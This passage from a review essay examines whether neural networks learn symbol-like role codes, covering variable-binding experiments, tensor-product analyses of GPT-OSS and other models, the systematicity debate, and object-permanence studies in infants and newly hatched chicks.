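Every network did well on new prompts of the kind it had trained on, so the experiment on tying tokens to roles is more useful. When every token was tied to one role, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and half only as B. The network could then infer the rule from the third token alone, by remembering which half it belonged to. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with larger vocabularies still answered correctly. This may be because remembering each token's role is easier than learning to compare tokens when there are 100 tokens, but not when there are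 10,000.

The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and nearly 100% with 500. The 5% is hard to reconcile with the 98% for networks whose tokens could fill either role, since the training curves for that experiment also come from a vocabulary of 100. Li and Webb do not explain the difference. It might be due to the size of the training sets (5 million prompts compared with 2 million) or to when the flip rate was measured, which strongly affects the result in small vocabularies. The comparison between 2 rules and 10 is confounded by pattern length, because the 2 rules were the usual three-token patterns and the 10 were five-token patterns such as ABCBA.

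The role code appeared late in the small-vocabulary networks. With 50 tokens, the network reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, a late jump to correct answers on new items, but here accuracy was already high and only the internal method changed. Memorizing whole prompts cannot explain the early accuracy, because about 11 million different prompts are possible with 50 tokens and the training set contained 2 million.

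Li and Webb attribute the early success to simple token statistics. Because these prompts assigned roles at random, those statistics cannot be links between tokens and roles. The network may have learned a separate test for each token, such as whether "di" occurs in both second and third place, which would work for all 50 tokens without a general comparison. A much smaller network, with two layers of two heads, took longer to become accurate than the larger one, but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the solution based on token statistics. If so, spare capacity can delay an abstract code, and a network that already answers correctly may still be changing its method.

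### The same code without attention

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, keeping the vocabulary at 10,000 in each test. One version used a single set of weights to produce queries, keys and values, so the network could no longer learn to separate how it finds an item from what it retrieves. Its flip rate was 100%. A second version replaced the direct comparison between queries and keys with a small network, and its flip rate was about 90%. A third gave each position its own weights outside the attention heads, and its flip rate was 100%.

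Li and Webb also trained a plain network with no attention, which received all the tokens of a prompt at once as a single long vector. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. When they tied more tokens to one role, the network's flip rate fell in the same way as the transformer's. They conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main reason symbolic mechanisms emerge.

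The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that attention is not necessary for this task. The plain network's design still helped, because it represented a token by the same 64 numbers, called its embedding, wherever the token appeared in the prompt. If the 1999 encoding were extended to a whole prompt, "di in second place" and "di in third place" would be unrelated input units. With shared embeddings, the network can learn to compare two places and apply the comparison to many tokens.

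In the role-reversal test, a token that had filled only role A in training appeared in second or fifth place for the first time. The plain network with 10,000 tokens handled it perfectly there. If the encoding had used a separate unit for each token in each place, this test would have been outside Marcus's training space.

Optimisation, as well as varied data, can influence whether a plain network forms an abstract code. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) examines plain networks that learn whether two objects are the same or different. Networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training learned the task from few examples and largely ignored irrelevant details.

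Li and Webb tested whether the effect of varied data extends to a different problem, linking entities to attributes. For example, the prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" requires the answer "tall", but the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings. Earlier work found that language models attach a shared internal label, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. Li and Webb looked for these labels by subtracting the average vector for "first pair" at the final token and adding the one for "second pair", or the reverse. If the network used the labels, this change should make it give the other entity's attribute.

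This worked on every test prompt when tokens could serve as either entities or attributes, and on 44% when each token could serve as only one of these. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near its maximum with all larger vocabularies. A plain network, now with eight blocks of layers instead of four, again reached 100%. The binding task makes it less likely that the main result is peculiar to ABA and ABB. But like those patterns, it has only two alternatives, so it does not test whether a network can track many bindings at once.

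### Tokens that never appeared in training

Marcus's training-space argument concerns items that a network has never encountered. Li and Webb's test prompts contained new combinations, but the tokens came from the training vocabulary. With 10,000 tokens and 2 million prompts, each token appeared in about 800 training prompts on average. In the binding task, Li and Webb calculated the average vectors from half of the entities and tested the swap on the other half, but this split does not mean that the second half was absent from training.

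The run with 200 prompts accidentally came closest to the required test. Those prompts could contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens, so most test tokens were completely untrained, and the network failed. This is not a fair test of the argument, because training on so few prompts might have failed anyway. Still, the experiments do not meet Marcus's demand. The Llama experiments do not meet it either, because their random tokens all came from a vocabulary the model had been trained to use.

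*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proved that a standard plain network, with a separate input unit for each symbol in each place, cannot learn relations that extend to symbols absent from training, however much data it receives. The proof, restated in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), uses a symmetry. Suppose a network learns to label pairs as "same" or "different" from examples that never include C or D. The units for "C in second place" and "D in second place" start with random weights, and nothing in training distinguishes them. The network's output, averaged over random starts, must therefore be the same for CC and CD. This confirms Marcus's argument for such networks, but does not apply directly to Li and Webb's plain network, because its embeddings are shared across places.

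Transformers can do better. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide one can learn to label patterns correctly even when every symbol is new. The error in its output is at most about

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance of failure, C is a constant, and ρ is a measure of variety that is low if any symbol appears too often. More examples of the same few symbols are not enough, because the second term shrinks only as variety increases. This theorem supports Li and Webb's emphasis on varied data.

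The proof trains only the transformer's final layer and leaves all earlier weights random. This works because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two symbols' vectors is large if the symbols are the same and close to zero if they differ. Even an untrained network can therefore detect when a symbol it has never encountered is repeated. This is an innate architectural ability in Elman's sense, much like the brain's weakened response to a repeated sound.

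Producing a new symbol is harder than recognising that it repeats. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol that was absent from training. This matters for ABA and ABB patterns, where the network must output the missing item. The failure resembles that of Marcus's network trained on even numbers. It disappears if each attention head has one extra adjustable weight that lets it pass on a vector unchanged. Another single-weight change, which makes tokens easier to compare, reduced the data needed for labelling about tenfold. Architecture can therefore be decisive, at least when the symbols are wholly new.

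Networks can also lose an ability to handle new tokens. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an earlier language model, from three random seeds and tested versions saved at successive points in training. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then used a decoder to identify which was which. Accuracy rose early in training but fell to chance by the end. The networks increasingly relied on stored information about particular words instead of the words' places in the sentence.

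Small networks trained on artificial sentences behaved the same way. Their accuracy on random tokens fell to zero, though most of them still used context for familiar ones. Anand and colleagues prevented this loss by resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. This made stored word knowledge unreliable, and the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on new tokens, but it also stopped them from learning anything lasting about common words. Resetting the embeddings only during an early phase, which Elman's classification would call a constraint on timing, let the networks handle new tokens and also retain knowledge of common words.

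These findings show that a network can learn a symbol-like ability and then lose it under further ordinary training. They are consistent with the late appearance of a role code in Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks, because a network can develop a general code for familiar tokens while losing the ability to process unfamiliar ones.

### Half a million prompts and two minutes of speech

The infants in the 1999 experiment heard 48 sentences. With a vocabulary of 10,000, Li and Webb's transformer needed about 480,000 prompts, at 24 per step, to master the patterns, and the plain network needed about 960,000. By these figures, the transformer needed about 10,000 times as many examples as the infants heard.

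But the two numbers measure different things. The network started with random weights and had to learn how to recognise and apply either rule. The infants had already heard seven months of speech, and their brains had whatever structure they were born with. The two minutes of speech are more like the single example in a test prompt, from which the trained network infers the rule without changing its weights. By that comparison, the network needs less evidence than the infants received. And since the large replications failed, 48 sentences is not an established figure for how much speech infants need to learn a rule.

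The network's training was also unlike any infant's experience of speech. Every prompt followed one of the rules, both rules were equally common, and the network received an exact correction after each prediction. The experiments show that gradient descent can build a reusable code for a relation between familiar items without symbols set by hand in the starting weights. This weakens the claim that such a code must be innate in any learner, but it cannot show that an infant's ordinary experience would be enough to produce one.

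## Whether networks store which word fills which role

The networks in the last section tracked two roles, A and B, in patterns of three tokens. Ordinary sentences have more roles, and the same word can fill different ones. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so a system that understands both must represent which animal does the chasing. Critics of neural networks have long argued that a network could do this only by implementing a system of symbols.

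### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. A mind that works with symbols has this property automatically, because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different positions, and the process that builds one can build the other.

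A network that infers A from "A and B" will not necessarily infer C from "C and D". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network with one unit for "A and B" and another for "A". If the first unit comes to activate the second, the network infers A from "A and B", but only because of correlations in its training. In logic, the inference holds for any two statements because each is part of the larger statement.

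Fodor and Pylyshyn also examined an obvious repair: giving the network a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "John-subject" and "Mary-object". These features work for "John loves Mary", but they are the same for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "subject of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. The alternative is to build features out of reusable parts by rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could do this, but thought it conceded their argument, because the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only implement them.

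*Systematicity redux* describes this challenge as a dilemma in which a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and is no alternative to symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing them. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

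### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out a general method for building structured representations from vectors. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid of products, the tensor product f ⊗ r. The representation of a whole sentence is the sum of these grids:

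T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Vectors of two numbers are enough for an example that omits the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Let "dogs" be (1, 2) and "cats" be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Simply adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences and loses the difference between them. The tensor products preserve it (a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid):

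| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | [1, 1; 2, 2] | [3, −3; 1, −1] | [4, −2; 3, 1] |
| cats chase dogs | [3, 3; 1, 1] | [1, −1; 2, −2] | [4, 2; 3, −1] |

The subject of the first sentence can be found by taking the dot product of each row of the sum with the subject vector. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the subject vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for "dogs". Using the object vector instead gives (6, 2), or (3, 1) after division, which is the vector for "cats". The same steps applied to the second sentence return "cats" as the subject.

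The readout is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular, so the object contributes nothing when the subject's role vector is used. Role vectors that are not perpendicular also allow an exact readout, with a slightly different calculation, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers therefore allow an exact readout of only two roles, and adding a role for the verb would require a third number. If the subject and object had the same role vector, the two sentences would again have identical representations.

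This method doesn't need a separate feature for every word in every role. A vocabulary of 1,000 words and three roles needs 1,003 vectors instead of 3,000, and a new word can immediately be represented in each role. But the method combines reusable parts by rule, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation of symbols. It also shows only that a network could be designed with such a code, not that training would produce one.

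### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces a representation of which word fills which role. They quote a 1990 remark by Smolensky, a co-author, that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak to acquire representations of language.

Their method, DISCOVER, starts with an already trained network. In the simplest case, an encoder turns a list of letters such as Q M Z into a vector E, and a decoder uses E to produce the reversed list. The researchers choose a set of possible roles and then fit an equation to the encoder's vectors:

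E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the two sides of the equation as close together as possible. W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the grid of products, because nothing in training forces a network to arrange its numbers as a designer would. The researchers then give the decoder the equation's vectors in place of the encoder's and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

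They tried five sets of roles, shown here for the letter M in the list Q M Z C:

| Basis of the roles | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third from the end | 6 |
| Position from both ends | second and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | present | 1 |

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy lists of up to six letters, reverse them, or interleave letters from the two ends. They used four designs: a plain network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer whose decoder could read only one vector. For each task, they trained ten copies of each design from different random weights. When positions were counted from both ends, the decoders' average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other. The lowest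 score among the ten recurrent networks that reversed lists was 99.98%. The random starting weights evidently did not determine whether a network formed such a code, but because each copy had its own equation, we cannot tell from these results whether the copies used the same vectors.

Despite its many adjustable numbers, the equation did not fit well with every choice of roles. Roles based on neighbouring letters always did worse than positions counted from both ends, even though there were about 35 times as many of them. Positions counted from the left are a reasonable way to record a list, but they gave a poor fit for the recurrent networks that reversed lists.

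The equation fitted less well when the task was to put letters in alphabetical order. The original order doesn't matter for this task, and roles that ignore order worked reasonably well. But even the best set of roles reached only 87.1% for the transformer and 93.5% for the recurrent network. These networks may have had only a rough role-filler structure or used roles that the researchers did not try.

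### From lists to language models

A language model has a vector for each token but none for the whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, the first token whose vector can reflect every word in the sentence. They studied seven openly available models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. These networks reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They were usually more than 85% accurate for lists of nouns and more than 50% accurate for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure.

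The equation's vectors worked just as well as the model's own for simple sentences and about as well for lists. For complex sentences they worked better. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstruction was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the equation's. McCoy and colleagues think that the model has a noisy role-filler code, that the reconstruction network learned to rely on it, and that the equation gives a cleaner version. This is plausible, but the researchers trained the reconstruction network, so its behaviour doesn't show that the language model uses the code.

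The best roles for complex sentences were also positions counted from both ends of the sentence, rather than "subject" and "object", even when the reconstruction network had to produce a grammatical analysis. The representation at the full stop apparently encodes mainly word order.

A more demanding experiment tested whether GPT-OSS could still answer correctly after researchers replaced its vectors with ones calculated from an equation. They did this at every layer, for all the parts of the prompt that varied between problems. The model did arithmetic with three numbers, drew conclusions from syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The most successful equation assumed that each token's vector recorded that token and all earlier ones, in roles specific to the task. With this equation, average accuracy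 on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

The equation describes only how GPT-OSS stores the problem. For "7 + −6 * 3", it specifies vectors that record the numbers and their positions, but not how the model's weights compute −11 from those vectors.

### Moving an adjective

If the model uses the separate parts of this code, changing one part should change its answer in a predictable way. Take the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet". McCoy and colleagues could subtract the fitted vector for "clever" as the object's adjective and add the one for "clever" as the subject's adjective:

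E′ = E − W(f_clever ⊗ r_object-adjective) + W(f_clever ⊗ r_subject-adjective).

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had received "The clever spy helped the poet". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective this way worked 98.0% of the time, moving a whole relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, across all six tasks, was 90.3%. These edits involve many different words and roles, so they are much less likely to have operated a simple two-way switch, as the swap between ABA and ABB in the previous section could have.

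The vectors of later tokens also contain information about "clever", so the researchers changed those too. When they changed only the vectors of the edited words, replacing one word with another worked nearly as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while information about structure is spread over several tokens.

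An edit like this might just move the adjective a certain number of words along. To check, the researchers compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, an edit calculated for one sentence would work on the other. It almost never did for sentences with prepositional phrases like these. But for some sentences with relative clauses, the other sentence's edit worked up to 61% of the time, compared with 100% for the sentence's own edit. The roles in GPT-OSS are therefore largely grammatical, but some seem to be mixed with word order.

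### Pairs left out of the fit

These edits do not rule out a code in which "clever as the subject's adjective" is a single unit with its own unrelated vector, like the "John-subject" feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. McCoy and colleagues built an encoder of this kind, with a random vector for every letter in every position. DISCOVER fitted it well, so a close fit alone is not evidence that a network combines separate vectors for fillers and roles.

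To tell the two codes apart, the researchers left certain pairs of letter and place out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the equation to lists in which A never came first, then used it to generate vectors for lists that began with A. If the network builds its vectors from shared parts, the equation can produce the missing combination from A in other places and other letters in first place. Otherwise its output is only a guess. There are n! ways to match n leftover letters to n empty places, so even a guess limited to these would be right only once in n! attempts (one in six for three missing pairs). DISCOVER failed this test completely on the encoder with unrelated vectors and passed it on one built from tensor products.

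Most of the trained networks passed. The exceptions were the transformer that interleaved letters, the first layers of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In the examples that the researchers used to tune the method, with two missing pairs, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms, 100% for code and all three sentence tasks, and 43% for arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%. The test therefore gives no good evidence that GPT-OSS represents numbers separately from their places, even though arithmetic is a standard example of symbolic thinking.

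But that failure might come from the method. To pass the test, DISCOVER often needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. Without it, the equation could assign every pair its own vector. In three language models with five missing pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the penalty did not create these successes. The analysis can therefore easily miss a structure that is there.

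### Using symbols or fitting a description

A symbolic account can describe either the problem a system solves or the representations and steps it uses to solve it. The vision scientist David Marr called these the computational and algorithmic levels. Griffiths and colleagues use this distinction to argue that symbols describe the problem well for both people and networks, but they leave open whether networks also implement symbols internally. Behaviour alone cannot settle this. About 67% of the sentences that even GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data, and this kind of novelty once counted as a sign of symbols.

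McCoy, who co-wrote both papers, and his colleagues now claim that symbols also matter inside the networks. Their best evidence is that the equation predicts vectors for pairs left out of the fitting, and that edits made with its parts reliably change the model's answers. An equation that merely summarised the vectors it was fitted to would do neither. At least outside arithmetic, GPT-OSS stores words and roles in a reusable form and uses that information.

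For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a symbol system must also have processes that operate on representations according to their structure, as the rule for "and" applies to any pair of statements. The edits show that GPT-OSS's processing responds to roles, but they don't show that it applies one rule to everything that can fill them. McCoy and colleagues say they do not explain how the networks produce or process this structure.

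The old complaint about the number of features still partly applies. DISCOVER combines words with roles, but each role is an indivisible label. For sentences with two clauses, McCoy and colleagues used six roles, including "subject of the first sentence" and "subject of the second sentence", and a third clause would need three more. Their equation for passive sentences had 1,130 roles, and the one for Python programs had 3,771. Tensor products can build complex roles from simpler ones, but these experiments did not test whether trained networks do so. Someone who agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore accept every result and still doubt that the networks use a general rule to represent one clause inside another.

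Systematicity also concerns what a thinker can do with a new combination. The researchers withheld the missing pairs only from the equation, not from the networks' training. In earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a co-author of the DISCOVER paper, networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may make representations systematic only for the combinations it includes. A mind with the architecture that Fodor and Pylyshyn described would not have this limitation. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people are not perfectly systematic either, since both people and language models judge logical arguments less accurately when world knowledge interferes.

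McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate position that Smolensky calls limitivism, in which networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They mention more training, larger networks and greater numerical precision as candidates for the limit but don't commit to one, which makes the position hard to test. They cite the 90.3% success rate of the edits as evidence that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic, but an imperfect equation could produce the same failures. For example, the equation used the same roles in all 25 layers, which they admit may be wrong. The improvement from 71% to 96% in reconstructing sentences is better evidence, because there the equation worked more reliably than the model's own vectors.

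### What the networks were not given

McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that this structure was innate in the networks, and conclude that symbolic structure can emerge through learning. The list networks are the clearest evidence for this, because they started with random weights and were trained only on letters. But an exact rule produced the answer for each training list, so much of the structure may have come from the data, as it may have in language models.

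People also learn language from far less data than large language models do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that human learners receive 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large language models, and report that models trained on the smaller amount have much less impressive linguistic abilities. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning as much as people do from so little experience might require a predisposition towards symbols. They cite several studies as evidence that very young infants process symbols, including the 1999 syllable experiment, whose result the large replications did not reproduce. They also suggest fitting their equation to recordings of brain activity, because their results from artificial networks do not establish that brains store words and roles in this way.

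## What infants and newly hatched chicks expect of objects

The best evidence that people start life with structured representations comes from research on objects, not from the syllable experiments. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, adults take for granted that it still exists, an assumption psychologists call object permanence. Jean Piaget observed that infants do not search for a hidden toy until eight or nine months, and concluded that they lack object permanence before then. Later experiments found signs of object permanence within the first few months, and Spelke argues that babies do not have to learn it.

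### Core knowledge of objects

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, summarises her 2022 book, which proposes six systems of core knowledge. The system for objects rests on a few principles:

- **Cohesion:** an object moves as a connected, bounded whole.
- **Continuity:** it follows an unbroken path and does not jump from place to place.
- **Solidity:** two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time.
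- **Contact:** objects affect each other's motion only when they touch (this one comes from her earlier accounts).

The principles apply equally to a car and a grape. A representation of "an object behind the screen" would then be symbol-like in one respect, because it stays the same whatever the object is. The most striking evidence comes from Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996), who showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that emerged in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the screen came away, the infants did not look longer at one object than at two. They had noticed that the toys differed, since they looked longer at the alternation of duck and shoe than at two identical shoes. In a related experiment with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did look longer when only one object remained. Infants apparently work out how many objects there are from the objects' paths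 and ignore what kind of objects they are.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have suggested that such a system might work like the physics engine in a video game. It would hold a rough model of each object's size, shape, mass, position and motion, and calculate from these where everything will be a moment later. Repeating the calculation would let it track an object that has gone out of sight. Carey thinks that core representations are image-like, unlike the language-like representations of explicit thought. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, answers that a physics engine is both, because it uses language-like computations to produce an image-like simulation. Measuring looking times cannot settle this, since either format could produce the same expectations.

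Spelke also gives several marks of a core system. It is ancient and shared with distantly related animals, appears early, works automatically and unconsciously, and keeps the same limits throughout life. None of these marks makes a system innate by definition. In her response to the commentaries, she calls a system innate if it works at the infant's first effective informational encounters with the things it applies to. This definition allows for development before birth, including changes caused by the brain's own activity. It is also a demanding test, because most infants have watched thousands of things disappear and return by the time they reach a laboratory.

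### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that does not require infants to search. A screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest (habituated). The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen and showed two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

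The infants had already grown bored with the full rotation, so a preference for new movements should have made them look longer at the shorter one. Instead, they looked longer at the full rotation, which the box should have made impossible. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the result to 4½-month-olds and to those 3½-month-olds who habituated quickly. Control infants, who had no box in the screen's path, showed no preference for the full rotation.

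However, infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, as Gerken's nine-month-olds did, especially when they have not finished processing it. A box that suddenly appears gives them more to process, so they might prefer the familiar rotation even if they have no expectations about the box. The control infants' results do not rule this out, because those infants saw a simpler scene.

In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) separated these explanations by changing what infants saw first. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full rotation with no block, a 120-degree rotation that stopped at a block, or a full rotation that seemed to pass through a block. All the infants then saw these three events and a 120-degree rotation with no block. If impossibility attracts attention, infants should have looked at the rotation through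 the block longer than its novelty or familiarity would predict. The researchers concluded that novelty and familiarity determined the looking times. With an average of only 12 infants per starting event, the study could have missed a small effect of impossibility, but the original result now has more than one plausible explanation.

*Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* describes other experiments, in which infants watched a toy mouse travel along a track behind a screen. At 2½ months, infants looked longer when the mouse passed between two separate screens without appearing in the gap. The paper calls this "surprise", meaning heightened attention after a violated expectation, and makes no claim about emotion. The infants did not react when a strip joined the screens at the top, although the mouse should have been visible beneath it. Infants begin to consider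 an object's height at about 3½ months. So their expectations start early but become more precise over weeks in which they could be learning.

Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, in a commentary on Spelke's book, object to drawing rich conclusions from how long babies look. Spelke replies that looking is a form of exploration guided by what infants already know, and that studies of reaching support all the findings about objects that she cites. For example, five-month-olds reach in the dark for an object they have just seen. This is good evidence that they remember the object and its location, but it does not show that they expect solid things to block each other.

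Yuko Munakata and three colleagues (1997) offered a different explanation for the gap between looking and searching. They trained a small recurrent network to predict when a hidden object would reappear. With training, the network's internal activity for the hidden object grew stronger and lasted longer. Weak activity was enough to drive the output that stood for looking, but reaching needed stronger activity. If infants work this way, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they have object permanence at five months. The network also shows that error-driven learning can produce a representation that outlasts its stimulus, though the researchers gave it a simple, regular world with very few objects.

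### Newborns and a half-hidden rod

Newborns have had less time to learn, but studies of them conflict. This line of research began with Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983), who showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. After habituation, they removed the block to show either one rod or two short pieces with a gap. Infants who had seen a still rod looked equally at both, but those who had seen its visible ends move together looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had perceived a single rod and found the gap new. In a later experiment, the infant's chair moved with the rod, so the rod's image stayed in the same part of the infant's visual field. The infants still perceived one rod, which suggests that they were responding to its movement through space and not merely to movement across the eye.

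Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a similar test in *Newborn and older infants' perception of partly occluded objects* (1990). Unlike four-month-olds, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, so they had probably perceived two separate pieces. In *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants* (2006), Eloisa Valenza and colleagues replaced the smooth movement with stroboscopic motion, in which the rod disappears from one position and immediately appears in another. These newborns looked longer at the two pieces, as four-month-olds do.

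Spelke takes this as evidence that newborns can perceive a complete object, using a structure below the cortex called the superior colliculus, which responds to rapid stroboscopic motion. On this view, Slater's newborns failed because they could not use the smooth movement. This is plausible because newborn vision is poor, but it depends heavily on the word "effective" in her definition of innateness. If any failure can be explained by saying that the encounter was not effective, only successes count as evidence. Independent measurements of which movements newborns can see would make the claim easier to refute. Both studies also used a partly visible object, so even a clear success would not show that newborns expect a fully hidden object to persist.

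Brief experience helps slightly older infants follow hidden objects. Scott Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer (2003) recorded infants' eye movements as they watched a ball pass behind a screen. Six-month-olds often looked ahead to where the ball would reappear, but four-month-olds rarely did. After watching the ball move without the screen for about two minutes, four-month-olds looked ahead much more often. They may have learned that objects follow continuous paths, or already known this and learned only to follow this ball.

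### Chicks with a known visual history

*Origins of Knowledge*, a review of animals that are mobile soon after birth, notes that evidence from infants a few months old is compatible with both early learning and unlearned abilities. Researchers cannot ethically raise babies in the dark to test which explanation is right, but they can raise chicks this way. Chicks walk soon after hatching and become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, a process called imprinting. The object is usually the hen in nature, but a ball or an image on a monitor also works. Because the chick tries to stay close to the object, its movements indicate where it expects the object to be.

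Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara used this method in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011). They raised each chick alone with a small object and accustomed it to rejoining the object behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared from the chick's view, and the chick then faced two different screens, only one of which had the height, width or slant needed to hide the object. The chicks chose that screen, even when they had never been able to touch or peck the object. Hiding was not new to them, since they had seen the object go behind screens during training, but they could not have learned from identical screens that an object's size limits where it can be.

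Chicks have not succeeded in every experiment. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, cites studies in which chicks had difficulty using the direction an imprinted ball was moving before it disappeared to predict where it had come to rest. Chicks often do better when the task involves a social partner, so failures may reflect motivation. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) used a looking measure, which makes chicks easier to compare with infants. They argue that chicks can represent the absence of an object behind a screen as well as its presence.

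Controlled rearing also tests how much a chick needs to see before it can recognise an object. Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks for a week with a single virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. In the second week, they recognised it from viewpoints they had never seen, despite large changes in its appearance. The chicks had formed a representation that stayed stable across many new views, though they had already seen how the object's appearance changed as it turned. The type of image also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

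### A world where hidden objects change places

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks need to see objects being hidden to develop object permanence, and whether contrary experience changes what they expect. The researchers hatched chicks in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to carry them to their chambers. Each chamber had a monitor at either end and contained no real objects. The chicks were fed grain because a heap of grain does not hold together as an object does.

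In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red virtual object that moved around an empty room and never went behind anything. From the fifth day, a chick could start a test by approaching the object. Two virtual screens then rose beside it. In some trials, the object moved behind one of them. In others, a screen slid to the middle, covered the object, and slid back with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near.

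In the second experiment, eight more chicks saw thousands of hiding events before the tests. For four of them, the object always reappeared from behind the screen where it had vanished. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, which would be impossible for an object moving along a continuous path. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks got no further evidence of where the object was.

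| What the chicks saw first | How the object disappeared in the test | Effect size over two minutes (d) | Chicks favouring the screen that continuity predicts, first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | It moved behind a screen | 2.31 | 8 of 8 |
| No hiding | A screen covered it and moved back | 1.45 | 7 of 8 |
| Reappearance from the same screen | It moved behind a screen | 2.29 | 4 of 4 |
| Reappearance from the opposite screen | It moved behind a screen | 2.00 | 4 of 4 |

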